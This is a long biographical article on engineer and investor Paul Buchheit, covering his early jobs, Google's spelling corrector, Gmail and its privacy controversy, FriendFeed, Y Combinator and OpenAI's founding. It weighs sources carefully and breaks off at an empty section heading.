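# Paul Buchheit: a career from Gmail and FriendFeed to Y Combinator, and how it bears on Buchheit's views of AI

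## Education, first jobs and early work at Google

Paul Buchheit is an American software engineer and investor who created Gmail, Google's email service. He also built the first prototype of AdSense, Google's system for matching advertisements to the text of the web pages they appear on, and suggested "Don't be evil" as a company value. After leaving Google he co-founded FriendFeed, a social media company, and later became a partner at Y Combinator (YC), a startup accelerator that gives many young companies a small investment and advice in return for shares. He is also a co-founder of the investment firm Standard Capital, a role that became public in June 2025.

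Interviewers ask Buchheit about AI partly because of the people he worked with. At Google he helped hire one of the engineers behind today's language models, and he was at YC when discussions there led to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Most current AI runs on neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units and learn the strength of each connection (its weight) from examples. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. An open model, which Buchheit usually calls "open source", is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

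### Education and first jobs

Buchheit grew up in Webster, New York, where he taught himself to program in C on a computer with one megabyte of memory. He told The Social Radars, a podcast hosted by YC co-founder Jessica Livingston and Carolynn Levy, that he bought the compiler for $11 at an amateur radio flea market. At 16 he earned $8 an hour rewriting the control software for a factory machine that fed metal bars into a grinder. His father was a talented electrical engineer at Xerox, which Buchheit calls a dysfunctional big company, and seeing him work there made Buchheit want to avoid doing the same.

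In fall 1994 he entered Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland on a scholarship that covered most of the tuition. He was also attracted by the campus network, which already had fiber to every dorm room and classroom. The university lists undergraduate and graduate degrees in computer engineering for him, both from 1998. Some biographies, including a 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Paul Buchheit*, give computer science instead, but the university is the better authority on its own degrees.

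Buchheit wrote his first neural network as a student, in about 1995 by his own account. He described it in *Gmail Creator Paul Buchheit On AGI, Open Source Models, Freedom*, an August 2024 episode of YC's Lightcone podcast. The network had three layers and roughly a hundred weights, and it recognized FIGlet characters, which are large letters made of ordinary keyboard symbols. It was a toy version of the software that reads scanned text.

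The perceptron, an early neural network, was in effect a single unit that multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and output 1 if the sum exceeded a threshold. Buchheit recounts that interest collapsed when research showed that a perceptron cannot compute XOR, the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, then either input alone must give 1, so a > t and b > t. When both inputs are 0, the output must be 0, so t is at least 0. When both inputs are 1, the output must also be 0, so a + b is at most t. But the first two conditions make a + b greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative, so the requirements contradict each other. Adding a layer of units between input and output makes it possible to compute XOR.

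Even so, Buchheit remembers interest in the field fading again until deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, took off in the early 2010s. The neural network he built as a student in 1995 was therefore unfashionable. He makes no larger claim for it, and contrasts its hundred weights with the trillions in current models.

Buchheit probably interned at Microsoft in 1995, when he was 17. Mike Solana's 2024 interview, *The Tech Insurgent's Battle for the Future*, gives that year but says he was 18. For a summer internship, both cannot be right, because Buchheit was born on November 7, 1977, and was 17 all that summer. He was 18 in the summer of 1996, but he told The Social Radars that he had no job then because he had applied for only a couple, and that he spent the time in a Cleveland basement trying to write a web-based email service. In *The Path to 100B*, a talk for YC's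 Startup School, Buchheit (2022) gave the same year and the same reason for not having a job. Solana's account also puts the email idea after Microsoft.

At the end of the summer, the interns went to a barbecue at Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates's house, where the conversation turned to the internet. As Buchheit remembers it, Gates thought the internet was fine for technical people but everyone else would want something more curated. Microsoft was then building an alternative, which Buchheit compares to a newsstand where people could safely find *Time* magazine. He came away convinced that he knew more about the future than the richest man in the world. Microsoft did not invite him back, after he told the person leading work on its browser, Internet Explorer, that the ideas behind it were bad and it had an obvious security hole. This account is Buchheit's own recollection almost thirty years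 later, and hindsight may have shaped it.

After graduating, Buchheit took a job at Intel. He wanted to work at a startup but knew nobody who did, and he chose Intel largely because it would get him to Silicon Valley. The job consisted of three rotations through different groups. He stayed for about a year and found it draining. In the Startup School talk, he recalled friends in their early twenties admiring a pension plan that would let them retire at around 55, which seemed to him like putting thirty years of his life in a box and burying it. *Founding father*, a profile on the trade site Telecoms.com, also lists Sun Microsystems among his early employers, but he doesn't mention that job in his account on The Social Radars.

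He was also enthusiastic about Linux, the free operating system that anyone can inspect and modify, at a time when large companies distrusted it. Google ran its search engine on a cluster of Linux machines, so the company appeared regularly on Slashdot, the technology news site where Buchheit got most of his information. He emailed his résumé to between six and ten companies. The email to Google bounced because of a fault in the company's mail server, so he sent it again the next day.

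Google was one of two companies that interviewed Buchheit. The other asked him trivia about networking standards, while Google's engineers asked how he would find out why a server was running slowly and talked through the diagnosis with him. Only Google made an offer, and he joined in June 1999 as employee number 23. He told Livingston (2007), in *Founders at Work*, that he was not particularly convinced the company would succeed and just thought it would be more fun than Intel.

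### The spelling corrector

Google gave Buchheit two projects when he joined, an advertising system and a search engine for products. He shared them with Marissa Mayer, who had started about a week before him. The product search never launched, but while working on it Buchheit read the logs of what people typed into Google. As he recalls, about a third of the queries contained a misspelling. He is a poor speller himself, and correcting queries looked like a far easier way to improve the results than refining the search engine.

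So he added the first version of "Did you mean", the line that offers a corrected query. It used an existing spelling program, and for the main search engine Google licensed one from another company. Such programs looked up each word in a dictionary and, if it was missing, looked for listed words within a small edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. This method often failed on proper names. "TurboTax", the name of a tax program, isn't in an ordinary dictionary, but "turbot" and "ax" are, so the corrector added a space and suggested "turbot ax".

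Buchheit's first fix was a statistical filter that blocked the silliest spelling suggestions, but it could not supply the correct spelling of a name that was missing from the dictionary.

Google, though, had a copy of the web and a huge record of past searches, which together contained nearly every name anyone was likely to look for. Buchheit began work on a corrector that would use this material, and meanwhile asked job candidates how they would build one. Most had no idea; he puts the share at two thirds in one interview and 80% in the other. One candidate, Noam Shazeer, gave an answer ahead of Buchheit's own thinking, and Google hired him.

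Shazeer started a few days before Christmas in 2000. Buchheit gave him his code, showed him how to run programs on Google's machines and left to visit family. When Buchheit came back two weeks later, Shazeer had built the spelling corrector that Google users came to know. It predicted the most likely correction from web pages and search logs, without a dictionary, and could even fix misspellings of "Buchheit".

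Statisticians usually write this kind of problem as follows. For a typed query q, consider each candidate c and choose the one that maximizes

P(c) × P(q | c).

The first factor is the probability that someone would write c at all, which a program can estimate by counting how often c occurs. The second is the probability that someone who meant c would type q. Buchheit's description is less formal but follows the same logic. "TurboTax" occurs constantly on the web and "turbot ax" almost never, so the first factor is enough for the program to leave the query unchanged. Nobody has to add a rule about tax software, and the counts change when a new product appears.

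The story has good independent support. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, from February 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Shazeer and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Shazeer confirmed that he joined Google at the end of 2000. Dean remembered the demonstration that Shazeer sent around the company in 2001, and how he enjoyed typing in things like "scrumbled uggs Bundict" and getting scrambled eggs benedict back every time. They thought the whole system had run on one machine.

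Shazeer went on to develop a central part of the transformer, the network design used in today's large language models. *AI Transformed*, an interview with him, identifies this part as multi-headed self-attention, which the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced. Buchheit jokes that Shazeer "invented AI", which overstates the role of one co-author among several. Shazeer agreed with Dean that the spelling corrector had also been a kind of language modeling, which assigns probabilities to pieces of text.

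For Buchheit, the episode illustrates that a system with enough data can become intelligent in a way that endless tinkering with small algorithms will not achieve. He says people at Google understood this very early. The corrector is a fair example, because a program that learned from use took only weeks to overtake his own filter, which was a patch on a system of fixed word lists. He also believes Google was always meant to be an AI company, and he paraphrases its mission to organize the world's information as gathering all the world's training data and feeding it to a giant supercomputer. Dean made a milder claim to Patel, that Google's ambition was always going to require fairly advanced AI.

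This second claim is harder to accept as history. Buchheit says on Lightcone that AGI was science fiction to Google's early staff, who were busy making search better. Shazeer wanted to work on AI in 2000, but he planned to earn enough money at Google to do it somewhere else. Asked whether he had suspected that ever larger versions of these word-counting models would turn into intelligence, he answered "Not really." Dean's experience also complicates the lesson about data. As an undergraduate in 1990, he wrote neural network software for a 32-processor machine and expected great things, but the method needed about a million times more computing power before it worked on real problems. Google's founders built large computer clusters and collected a great deal of text, both of which AI turned out to need, but it is easier to see a plan in this now than it was at the time.

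### "Don't be evil"

Buchheit also came up with "Don't be evil" during these years, at a meeting to decide on Google's values. By his account in *Founders at Work*, the company had invited a group of people who had been there for a while. Having come from Intel, he found the exercise slightly comical. He wanted something that was unlike the usual promises to strive for excellence and would be awkward to remove once it was on the list. He thought "Don't be evil" did both and was funny.

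The phrase was also "a bit of a jab", as Buchheit put it, at other search engines, which were selling places in their results and mixing these with the ordinary ones so that users could not tell which were advertisements. Buchheit and his colleagues regarded this as tricking people, and Google had always said it would never do it. So the phrase originally had a fairly definite meaning, about not exploiting the people who use the product, and had little to do with the wider conduct of a powerful company.

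The person running the meeting kept trying to push the suggestion to the bottom of the list. Buchheit and another engineer, Amit Patel, kept putting it back, and it made the final set. Patel then wrote it on whiteboards all over the building, which probably did as much as the meeting to make it known.

The sources disagree about when the meeting took place. Buchheit told Livingston that he believed it was early 2000, and several later profiles repeat the year. Google Operating System (2008), a blog about the company, reproduces a passage from John Battelle's book *The Search* that dates the meeting to July 19, 2001. In Battelle's account, about a dozen early employees attended, and the engineers rolled their eyes at items such as being on time for meetings. *Don't Do Evil*, a section of the book *Google Speaks*, also gives 2001, but its description is so close to Battelle's that it may not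 be independent. According to the 2022 Wikipedia entry, Amit Patel coined the phrase in 1999 and Buchheit proposed it at the meeting a year later.

Battelle gives an exact day, which suggests that he relied on more than memory, but Buchheit's remark that he "had just come from Intel" fits 2000 much better than a date two years after he joined Google. The year remains uncertain, though the claim for 1999 is the weakest of the three. In Battelle's passage, Patel remembers only that the engineers wanted a single statement to replace all the specific rules, and Buchheit is the one who then speaks up.

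Paul Graham, who co-founded YC, thought "Don't be evil" might be the most valuable thing Buchheit made for Google. In an essay that the Los Angeles Times' *FriendFeed* quoted in June 2008, he argued that companies grow by treating users well and become lazy once they can get away with treating them badly. He thought a public promise might hold off that decline because "people will hold you to it." When Kuria (2017), in *Paul Buchheit on Lessons Learned from Investing in 200+ Startups*, asked whether Google had stayed true to the motto, Buchheit replied that it had done about as well as an organization of its size can, and gave Google's cooperation with the Chinese government as a debatable case.

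## Gmail, AdSense and the lesson Buchheit drew about caution

Gmail began as an assignment. In the summer of 2001, Google co-founder Larry Page thought the company was moving too slowly, so he got rid of its engineering managers and gave projects directly to engineers. Buchheit recalled on The Social Radars that he was asked to build "some email thing", with no further specification. He told McCracken (2014), in *How Gmail Happened*, that the project "was an official charge" and not, as people often say, a product of "20 percent time", Google's policy of letting engineers spend part of the week on their own ideas.

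### From a mailbox search to a product

Buchheit had wanted something like Gmail since college. Students' mail usually downloaded to one computer, so they had to go back to their dorm rooms to read it. In 1996 he tried to fix this with web-based email, but he got bored after a couple of weeks. He concluded that he needs to have something working on the first day and then keep improving it.

Buchheit wrote the first version of Gmail in about a day, in August or September 2001. He had just helped build Google Groups, which searched Usenet, an old network of discussion boards. He wrote a script that made the messages in his own mailbox look like Usenet posts, loaded them into the Groups software and invited the other engineers to search them. They replied that it would be better with their own email. For the second version, he wrote a program that copied and indexed everyone's mail. He got around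 Google's internal security to do it, he told Solana in *Paul Buchheit, Gmail’s Architect*, the transcript of their 2024 interview. Then people wanted to reply to messages, so he added that feature.

The work continued in this way for two and a half years, and every new feature went live immediately. In his January 2009 blog post *Communicating with code*, Buchheit recalled that the team rewrote the part users see about six times and the part on the servers three times. Sanjeev Singh joined Buchheit after a month or two. Brian Rakowski became the first product manager in 2002, and Kevin Fox began designing the interface, then still rudimentary, in August 2003. About a dozen people were working on Gmail when it launched.

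The Gmail team aimed for a hundred happy users inside Google before launching. Buchheit added a one-question survey to Gmail asking whether people were happy with it, and visited those who answered no to find out what would change their minds. If someone wanted an exact copy of Microsoft Outlook, he crossed that person off the list. Some of them came around anyway, because Outlook had a bug that destroyed a mailbox once it reached two gigabytes, and Gmail then had the only copy of their email.

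### What was new

Buchheit designed Gmail around search. Most people at the time either deleted their email or sorted it into folders. When he watched colleagues manage their email, he found elaborate folder hierarchies they could not keep up with, and folders with names like "Inbox 2" for overflow from the first inbox. Good search made filing unnecessary, as long as users had room to keep everything.

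Google gave each Gmail user one gigabyte of storage, 250 times Yahoo's 4 megabytes and 500 times the 2 megabytes of Microsoft's Hotmail. *A 20-year email revolution that began on April Fool's Day* (Liedtke, 2024) equates this to about 13,500 messages, against 30 to 60 for the other two services. Some colleagues suggested 100 megabytes, still 25 to 50 times what competitors offered. Buchheit refused because he wanted people to stop thinking about space. He gave Gmail an "archive" button, which moved a message out of the inbox but kept it, and hid the delete command in a menu.

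Gmail also grouped messages into conversations. Earlier programs could show which message answered which, but Gmail put the whole exchange on one page and hid the quoted text repeated in replies. Fox found this grouping the hardest part of the design to explain to users.

Gmail's main technical change was its use of JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the browser. In the older services, nearly every click made the server send a complete new page. Gmail instead sent the browser a program that fetched only the data it needed from the server and redrew part of the screen. This made a web page respond much more like ordinary software, and most web applications now work this way.

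Storage was also a problem because Gmail couldn't collect a lost email a second time. Google's search software could throw data away after an error, since it would find the same web page again on its next pass. Buchheit was very afraid of losing mail, so he kept copies in different places and formats. He roughly recalled that the system ended up storing each message 13 times, so a full one-gigabyte mailbox would take up 13 gigabytes.

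Many people at Google opposed the project. Some thought the company should stick to web search, and others feared provoking Microsoft. Google's own products contained a single line of JavaScript, and senior engineers warned that a large JavaScript program would turn to garbage or that Microsoft would change its browser to break Gmail. (Microsoft later issued a patch that helped its browser handle Gmail.) One vice president wanted Google to copy AOL's email service. By launch, some people found Gmail too strange and others thought it wasn't strange enough for Google, and Buchheit heard that it would never reach a million users.

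### The advertising prototype

Gmail also needed to make money. Some colleagues wanted to charge for it, while Buchheit wanted it to be free so that as many people as possible would use it. Singh kept suggesting advertisements relevant to each message. Google already matched advertisements to search queries through keywords that advertisers chose, and the idea of matching them to other text had long circulated at the company. Most people thought that understanding the text would take some kind of advanced AI, and that nobody would click on the advertisements anyway. Buchheit thought they were probably right, but that it might be a fun experiment.

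He described the prototype in his 2009 post. First he copied all the advertisements and their keywords out of Google's database and filtered them with a few simple commands. Then he adapted a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which he and Matt Cutts had written to detect adult content for Google's safe search. He made each advertisement a category, so the program picked the advertisement that best fitted an email, and Gmail displayed it in a small box. The code was ugly and took a few hours to write.

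Buchheit released it to Gmail's users, who were then about 100 Google employees, and went home to sleep. The reaction was hostile, and he thinks someone may have used the word "blasphemous". Marissa Mayer, who was also working on Gmail, remembered wanting the ads removed at once because matching them to private mail seemed unsettling. She decided to wait until Buchheit woke up, and while she waited she began to find them useful. An email about lost sunglasses had brought up an ad for new ones, and the lunch menu had brought up an ad for balsamic vinegar. Page and Brin also liked the results.

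Google had assigned no staff to targeting advertisements to content and had marked the project as something it would not do. It now became a top priority. A separate team built AdSense and had a test version running within about six months. Buchheit remembers Shiva Shivakumar leading the engineering and Susan Wojcicki as product manager. AdSense put advertisements on other people's websites and contained none of Buchheit's code. Google announced it in 2003, before Gmail, so the announcement dates don't reflect the order in which the ideas developed. Buchheit deserves credit for showing that the idea could work, and the team for making it a business. In 2009 he concluded that showing people working code had persuaded them where argument had failed, and that companies should make it easy to try out ideas, especially bad ones.

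### The launch and the privacy dispute

Google chose to announce Gmail on April 1, 2004, partly because Brin liked the idea of an April Fools' joke that would still exist the next day. Then someone inside the company told the *New York Times*. To get ahead of the story, Google issued its press release at midnight Universal Time, when it was still March 31 in the United States. Buchheit thinks Gmail might not have launched without the leak. The team had not finished the code for creating accounts, and the address gmail.com did not work. The team had only 300 old computers that nobody else at Google wanted, enough for about 10,000 users, so Google admitted people by invitation. Bids for invitations on eBay passed $150.

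At first, critics could judge Gmail only by a web page promoting its storage, search and targeted advertising. Larry Page was "very surprised" by the questions about privacy, according to The Vindicator's *GOOGLE Company raises privacy concerns with plans to 'read' users' e-mail*. On April 6, 31 organizations and individual advocates asked Google to suspend scanning email to target advertisements and to publish limits on how long it kept data and how it combined data from different services. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Organizations Urge Google to Suspend Gmail* (2004) contains the full text of their letter.

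Google's main defense was that a computer, not a person, scanned the mail, as spam filters already did. The signatories answered that a spam filter removes something harmful, while Gmail added material from a third party every time a user opened a message. They also thought a computer could be at least as intrusive as a human listener, because it can store and connect far more information. Their chief worry, more than the advertising, was that once Google had built a system for scanning private messages around the world, a court could order the company to use it for law enforcement, and other companies or governments could copy it. They pointed out that the FBI had recently obtained an order making a car navigation company turn its system into a listening device.

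Buchheit wanted Gmail to have enough storage that people would never have to delete anything, but the critics saw a growing archive with no fixed limit. Google's terms said that messages might stay on its systems even after a user closed the account.

The chairman of Privacy International objected in InternetNews' *Privacy Pressure Applied to Google, Gmail* that, while Gmail users could accept the scanning in return for free storage, the people who wrote to them had not signed up for anything. Google called the advertisements a small trade-off and told The Washington Times (2004) that most messages would not carry any. It also told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that it scanned each message when the user opened it and kept no record of the "concepts" it extracted, as Grand Text Auto (2004) reported.

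That second assurance addressed part of the concern about storage, but an advertisement can still reveal what a message is about. Metroactive described a scenario in which an anti-gay group could buy advertisements aimed at people whose email suggested they were gay, then record the internet addresses of those who clicked. Brin said Gmail would not allow this.

In California, State Senator Liz Figueroa introduced a bill, SB 1822, to restrict e-mail scanning. Her original proposal, as Tech Monitor described it, required a user's express consent before a provider could scan outgoing mail. A provider could scan incoming mail only if the sender used the same service and had also agreed, with an exception for spam and viruses. Under these rules, Google could not have matched advertisements to any message from a Hotmail user, even if the recipient consented. Figueroa feared that companies would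 "use our e-mails to create profiles on us", according to CRN's *Calif. Senate OKs E-Mail Scanning Limits*. Page and Brin met her to argue their case.

On May 3 Figueroa amended the bill to drop the consent requirement and allow scanning for advertisements, and Google went from opposing the bill to being neutral. The Senate passed this weaker version 25 to 8 on May 27. The bill never became law, though some accounts suggest it did. The legislative record in Open States' *SB 1822* (2004) shows that it ended in the Assembly that November without further action.

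Three privacy groups also asked California's attorney general to investigate Gmail under the state's wiretapping law. According to the timeline in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Google's New Email Service, Gmail, Under Fire for Privacy Concerns* (2004), he replied in June that the rights of non-subscribers were "of particular concern", but that he lacked the information to say whether Google had broken the law. Privacy International complained to regulators in 17 countries.

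Google explained its policies in more detail and kept the advertisements. By 2012 Gmail had 425 million active users, which McCracken took as a sign that few people minded. The question was still in the courts when he wrote in 2014. The user count is weaker evidence of how people who only wrote to Gmail users felt, because they had not chosen the service.

### Gatekeepers and insurgents

Twenty years after the launch, Buchheit used this history in a general argument about organizations. In his interview with Solana, he used "gatekeepers" for people whose job is to stop bad things from happening and "insurgents" for people who want to upset the existing order by creating something new.

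Buchheit argues that a hugely profitable company has so much to lose that the sensible rule for its employees is "don't blow up the goldmine." A risky product can bring bad publicity only if it launches. Over the years, cautious people rise and the others leave or learn to keep quiet. Buchheit imagines a Boeing engineer who thinks of using cheap car parts in a rocket. The idea would cause a scandal if it failed and cut Boeing's revenue if it worked, because under a cost-plus contract the customer covers the costs and pays a fee on top. The engineer therefore has no reason to mention it.

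Buchheit's main example from experience is Google's launch checklist. Every product had to pass it before release, and it kept growing because anyone who added an item gained some power over other people's launches. The team behind iGoogle, a home page that users could fill with small programs called widgets, got an item added that required every new product to have an iGoogle widget before it launched. The example suits Buchheit because it is hard to see what harm a compulsory widget could have prevented.

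He also argues that preventing harm prevents good. Nobody knows exactly what a new product will do, so a company that insists on no bad outcomes will release nothing. He would settle for 80 percent good. Companies also tend to answer each mistake with a permanent rule, and these rules stop people from solving old problems in new ways. Buchheit accepts that a large, successful company needs some gatekeepers, but believes that only a founder can hold them back for long. He extends the argument to AI.

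Gmail's history supports Buchheit's view of the role of founders. Page and Brin backed the project throughout, while many people below them wanted to kill it or turn it into something more familiar. The long development is weaker evidence, because much of the time went into rewriting the software, learning how not to crash browsers and winning over those hundred users. Opponents did cause some delay. A push to return to plain web pages distracted the team, and Buchheit could not get machines because people doubted that Gmail would launch, which made it harder to launch. Buchheit wrote in 2009 that "maybe we just got lucky with Gmail", and one success cannot show how many of the projects that Google's gatekeepers stopped should have been stopped.

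The objections also differed in kind. Some colleagues predicted that JavaScript would not work, or that nobody would switch email services, and Gmail's success proved them wrong. The privacy groups objected to Google scanning people's email, and Gmail's success gave them more reason for concern. In 2024 Buchheit admitted that "Google is reading your email" sounded "a little sketchy", but he treated the dispute mostly as bad publicity from a messy launch. He also said that Gmail's targeted advertisements never really became a great product. If so, Google might have given up the scanning without losing most of what people liked about Gmail, although it would have had to fund the service another way.

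Google then lacked some rules that most users would now want, and their absence helped Buchheit. He built the second version of Gmail by accessing his colleagues' mail, and the advertising prototype by copying a company database. He says Google's engineers can no longer do either. His testers were about a hundred coworkers who could complain to him in person. In 2009 he wrote that adding broken features was easy with 100 users who all worked for Google and much harder with 100 million.

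Buchheit was sometimes the cautious one. He proposed limiting Gmail sign-ups by invitation because the system would have collapsed if everyone had joined at once. Page objected that this was planning for failure, and agreed only after Buchheit described the limit as a way to make Gmail spread.

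## FriendFeed, Facebook, Y Combinator and the founding of OpenAI

Buchheit left Google in 2006, two years after Gmail's launch. He began investing his own money in startups that year, and then founded FriendFeed with three former colleagues: Sanjeev Singh, who had worked on Gmail almost from the start; Bret Taylor, the product manager who had launched Google Maps; and Jim Norris.

### FriendFeed and the "like" button

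By 2007 people were posting photos on Flickr, short messages on Twitter and longer pieces on blogs, and their friends had to visit each site to keep up. FriendFeed, which opened that October, gathered a person's posts from these services into one stream, where friends could comment on them. It drew about a million visitors a month.

FriendFeed was supposed to show new posts immediately, which was hard on the web servers of the time. Each browser waiting for new posts held a connection open, and many servers used a separate process or thread for each connection, so a few thousand idle visitors could overload a machine. FriendFeed's engineers wrote Tornado, a web server that handles all its connections in a single loop and works on each one only when there is something to do. Facebook later released it as free software. The team also built its own storage system on top of MySQL, a common database.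 According to the developer Simon Willison, they stored whole objects in packed form instead of spreading them over fixed columns. This let them add a new kind of information without rebuilding a large table.

Buchheit wanted FriendFeed to stay close to its users. It had glass-walled offices and published a log of the changes to its code. In 2008 he told the Los Angeles Times that companies "tend to turn inward" as they grow, until insiders' opinions matter more than the product's success. This was an early form of his argument about gatekeepers, made years before he used it to explain Google's slowness with AI.

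Short biographies often credit FriendFeed with inventing the "like" button, as KG (2025) does in *Letter #297*, an investor's newsletter. According to The Next Web (2017), the feature first appeared on FriendFeed on October 30, 2007, as a plain blue text link. Facebook introduced its version on February 9, 2009, and soon faced accusations of copying.

Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth gave the company's side of the story. In his account, as retold in *A cursed project* (Speed, 2015), he and his colleagues were discussing an "awesome button" in July 2007, before FriendFeed had opened. He also searched his old email and concluded that nobody at Facebook had noticed FriendFeed's button, though one person's email can hardly prove that.

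The idea of a Like button is older than FriendFeed's or Facebook's version. Liedtke (2025), in *The Like button almost didn't make it onto Facebook*, describes a thumbs-up sketch that Bob Goodson, an employee of the review site Yelp, drew in May 2005, and lists several other sites trying similar things. Goodson later wrote a book about the button with Martin Reeves. After three years of research, they concluded in an article for the business school IMD that it is "hard to say who should take credit". FriendFeed had a working button before Facebook did, but the claim that the idea began there doesn't hold up.

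The delay at Facebook also fits badly with Buchheit's later view that only a founder can hold back a company's gatekeepers, because here the founder was the one blocking the button. Mark Zuckerberg turned it down in November 2007, partly because he feared that people would click it instead of commenting or sharing. His employees got it approved a year later, after a data scientist showed that it increased the number of comments.

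### The sale and fifteen months at Facebook

Facebook announced on August 10, 2009, that it would buy FriendFeed, which had 12 employees. Facebook (2009) promised the four founders senior engineering and product roles but did not disclose the price. VentureBeat, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported a price of about $15 million in cash and roughly $32.5 million in Facebook stock, for a total of about $47.5 million, rounded up to $50 million in headlines.

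The stock figure was based on a value of $6.5 billion for all of Facebook's common shares, so the sellers were getting about half a percent of the company. Those shares would become far more valuable, but the holders earned them in stages over several years. Buchheit left after fifteen months and may not have collected all of his. He had also helped fund FriendFeed, joining Singh and the venture firm Benchmark Capital in a $5 million investment in 2008.

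Facebook kept FriendFeed running for a small, loyal group of users and closed it in April 2015.

Buchheit described his work at Facebook as "miscellaneous different things". The last was a tool that let people download their whole profile, including years of photos and messages, as a single file. He hoped other services, including Gmail, would offer the same. He did not work on the email product that Facebook was about to launch and had little desire to work on email again.

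In an interview on his last day at Facebook, the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook's Paul Buchheit talks about Facebook, Google and his new gig* (2010), Buchheit said that Zuckerberg took part in all the key product decisions in great detail, while Google's founders behaved more like venture capitalists, backing whatever interested them, from search to self-driving cars. He thought it useful to have seen both companies, because people at one as successful as Google start to believe that everything they do is right. He gave no sign of having fallen out with Facebook, and said he found the first stage of a startup, when a few people quickly put something together, more exciting. Taylor stayed and became Facebook's chief technology officer.

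### Investing and Y Combinator

Buchheit was by then one of the busiest private investors in Silicon Valley. He published his early results shortly after joining YC. He had invested $1.21 million in 32 companies from 2006 to 2008, and about half had since been sold or failed. VentureBeat reported that he had received $1.34 million so far, a gain of about 11 percent, and still held his shares in the other half.

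Most of the money probably came from very few companies. Buchheit's average investment was about $38,000. Heroku, a cloud hosting service, and Mint, a personal finance site, each returned more than ten times what he had put in. If those two investments were of average size, they brought in at least $756,000, over half of everything he had received. He advised other investors to assume they would lose their money and to plan on backing many companies.

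Graham first suggested that Buchheit join YC when Buchheit was busy starting FriendFeed, and raised the idea again several years later, in the summer of 2010. Buchheit wanted to work with new companies without having to get up at six to fix a server. By then he had invested in about 40 YC startups, which he thought was probably as many as anyone outside YC. Buchheit's appointment as a partner became public on November 12, 2010. He and Harj Taggar were the first partners YC had added since its founding in 2005, according to Roush's *Y Combinator Adds Buchheit, Taggar as Partners*. Buchheit had earlier backed Taggar's startup, Auctomatic. By 2017, when Kuria interviewed him, Buchheit had invested in more than 200 companies.

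His main addition to YC's program was group office hours, which he started in about 2012. Until then a partner had met each startup alone, and Buchheit found this "a little bit lonely". He tried putting about six startups in a room with a couple of partners. It worked much better than he expected, because when one founder had a problem, two others often had a solution. The founders also competed to impress each other. Later, Altman divided YC into five groups and announced on the Y Combinator blog that Buchheit would succeed him as managing partner of the core program for startups. Another group was a research organization called YC Research.

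### How OpenAI began

OpenAI grew out of the plans for YC Research. Buchheit described its origins on Lightcone in 2024, nine years after the events. In the early 2010s, he and his colleagues had watched deep learning programs learn to win video games, and AI began to seem like something that would arrive within a foreseeable time. Sam Altman, then YC's president, had heard Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, warn that AI would kill everyone and suggest regulating it. Altman asked his colleagues whether they should push for regulation.

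Buchheit opposed regulation, which he thought would only make things worse. He had little confidence that elected politicians would be wise or look far ahead. He argued that he and his colleagues should build AI themselves, so that they could influence its direction. They also worried that Google, which had recently bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, would keep the technology to itself. A laboratory at YC could share its work with the world, and YC's startups could build on it.

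AI researchers were expensive and nobody knew when their work would earn revenue, so Altman raised donations. Buchheit recalls that Musk, Graham and Livingston gave money and that YC contributed "some YC value". Altman also recruited the first team, including Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. As Musk became more involved, the project separated from YC and took the name OpenAI. Buchheit says he interviewed only one of the early researchers, Sutskever.

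Much of this can be checked because Musk later sued, accusing Altman of breaking promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and the lawsuit has made many of the founders' emails public. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026) reports that the case went to trial in 2026.

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". By November the plan was a nonprofit called YC AI. Musk replied that it should be "independent from (but supported by) YC, not what sounds like a subsidiary", and two days later asked for a less YC-centered announcement. Buchheit remembers Musk emailing the others to "get rid of the YC stuff", which is blunter than these messages but similar in substance. Field,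 who reviewed the trial exhibits for The Verge, also found that Altman seemed to want to rely heavily on YC at first.

The emails differ from Buchheit's story on regulation. In that first message Altman promised that the project would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". In June he planned to release a letter about regulation once the laboratory was under way, and he suspected that more people would be willing to support it after it was out. So Altman told Musk that he intended both to build AI and to support regulation, though he may have been saying what Musk wanted to hear. Either way, building AI instead of regulating it was Buchheit's own position, and it isn't safe to treat it as OpenAI's founding policy.

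The 2015 emails don't mention Buchheit either. He had good reason to be in the conversation, and nothing in the record contradicts him, but the account of his advice comes from his own memory. It is also unclear whether he gave the advice before Altman wrote to Musk and, if he did, how much it mattered.

Buchheit says OpenAI attracted researchers by promising that their work would not be locked away. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup", so at least two of the founders saw the openness that Buchheit valued as temporary.

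### What "original investor in OpenAI" means

Standard Capital, the investment firm Buchheit now helps run, describes him on its website as an "original investor in OpenAI". OpenAI had no original investors in the ordinary sense, because it started as a nonprofit and people who give to a nonprofit receive no shares, although Musk had suggested pairing the nonprofit with a normal company.

The phrase could mean that Buchheit donated at the beginning, although he did not include himself when he named Musk, Graham, Livingston and YC as contributors in 2024. It could also refer to YC's contribution, since he was a partner there. The "YC value" was probably at least partly stock. A draft job offer from November 2015 included a salary of $175,000 and 0.25 percent of each group of startups that YC funded while the researcher was there. That would have given OpenAI's staff a share in YC's companies,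 but it would not have given YC's partners a share in OpenAI.

A third possibility is that he invested later. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, and he could have bought a stake in it any time since, either directly or through a fund. His Standard Capital biography lists OpenAI among his notable investments, with companies such as Stripe, Airbnb and DoorDash, but gives no date or amount. He has therefore probably had some financial interest in OpenAI. The word "original" is better evidence that he was involved at the start than that he owned shares from the start.

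### Standard Capital and Buchheit's interests in AI

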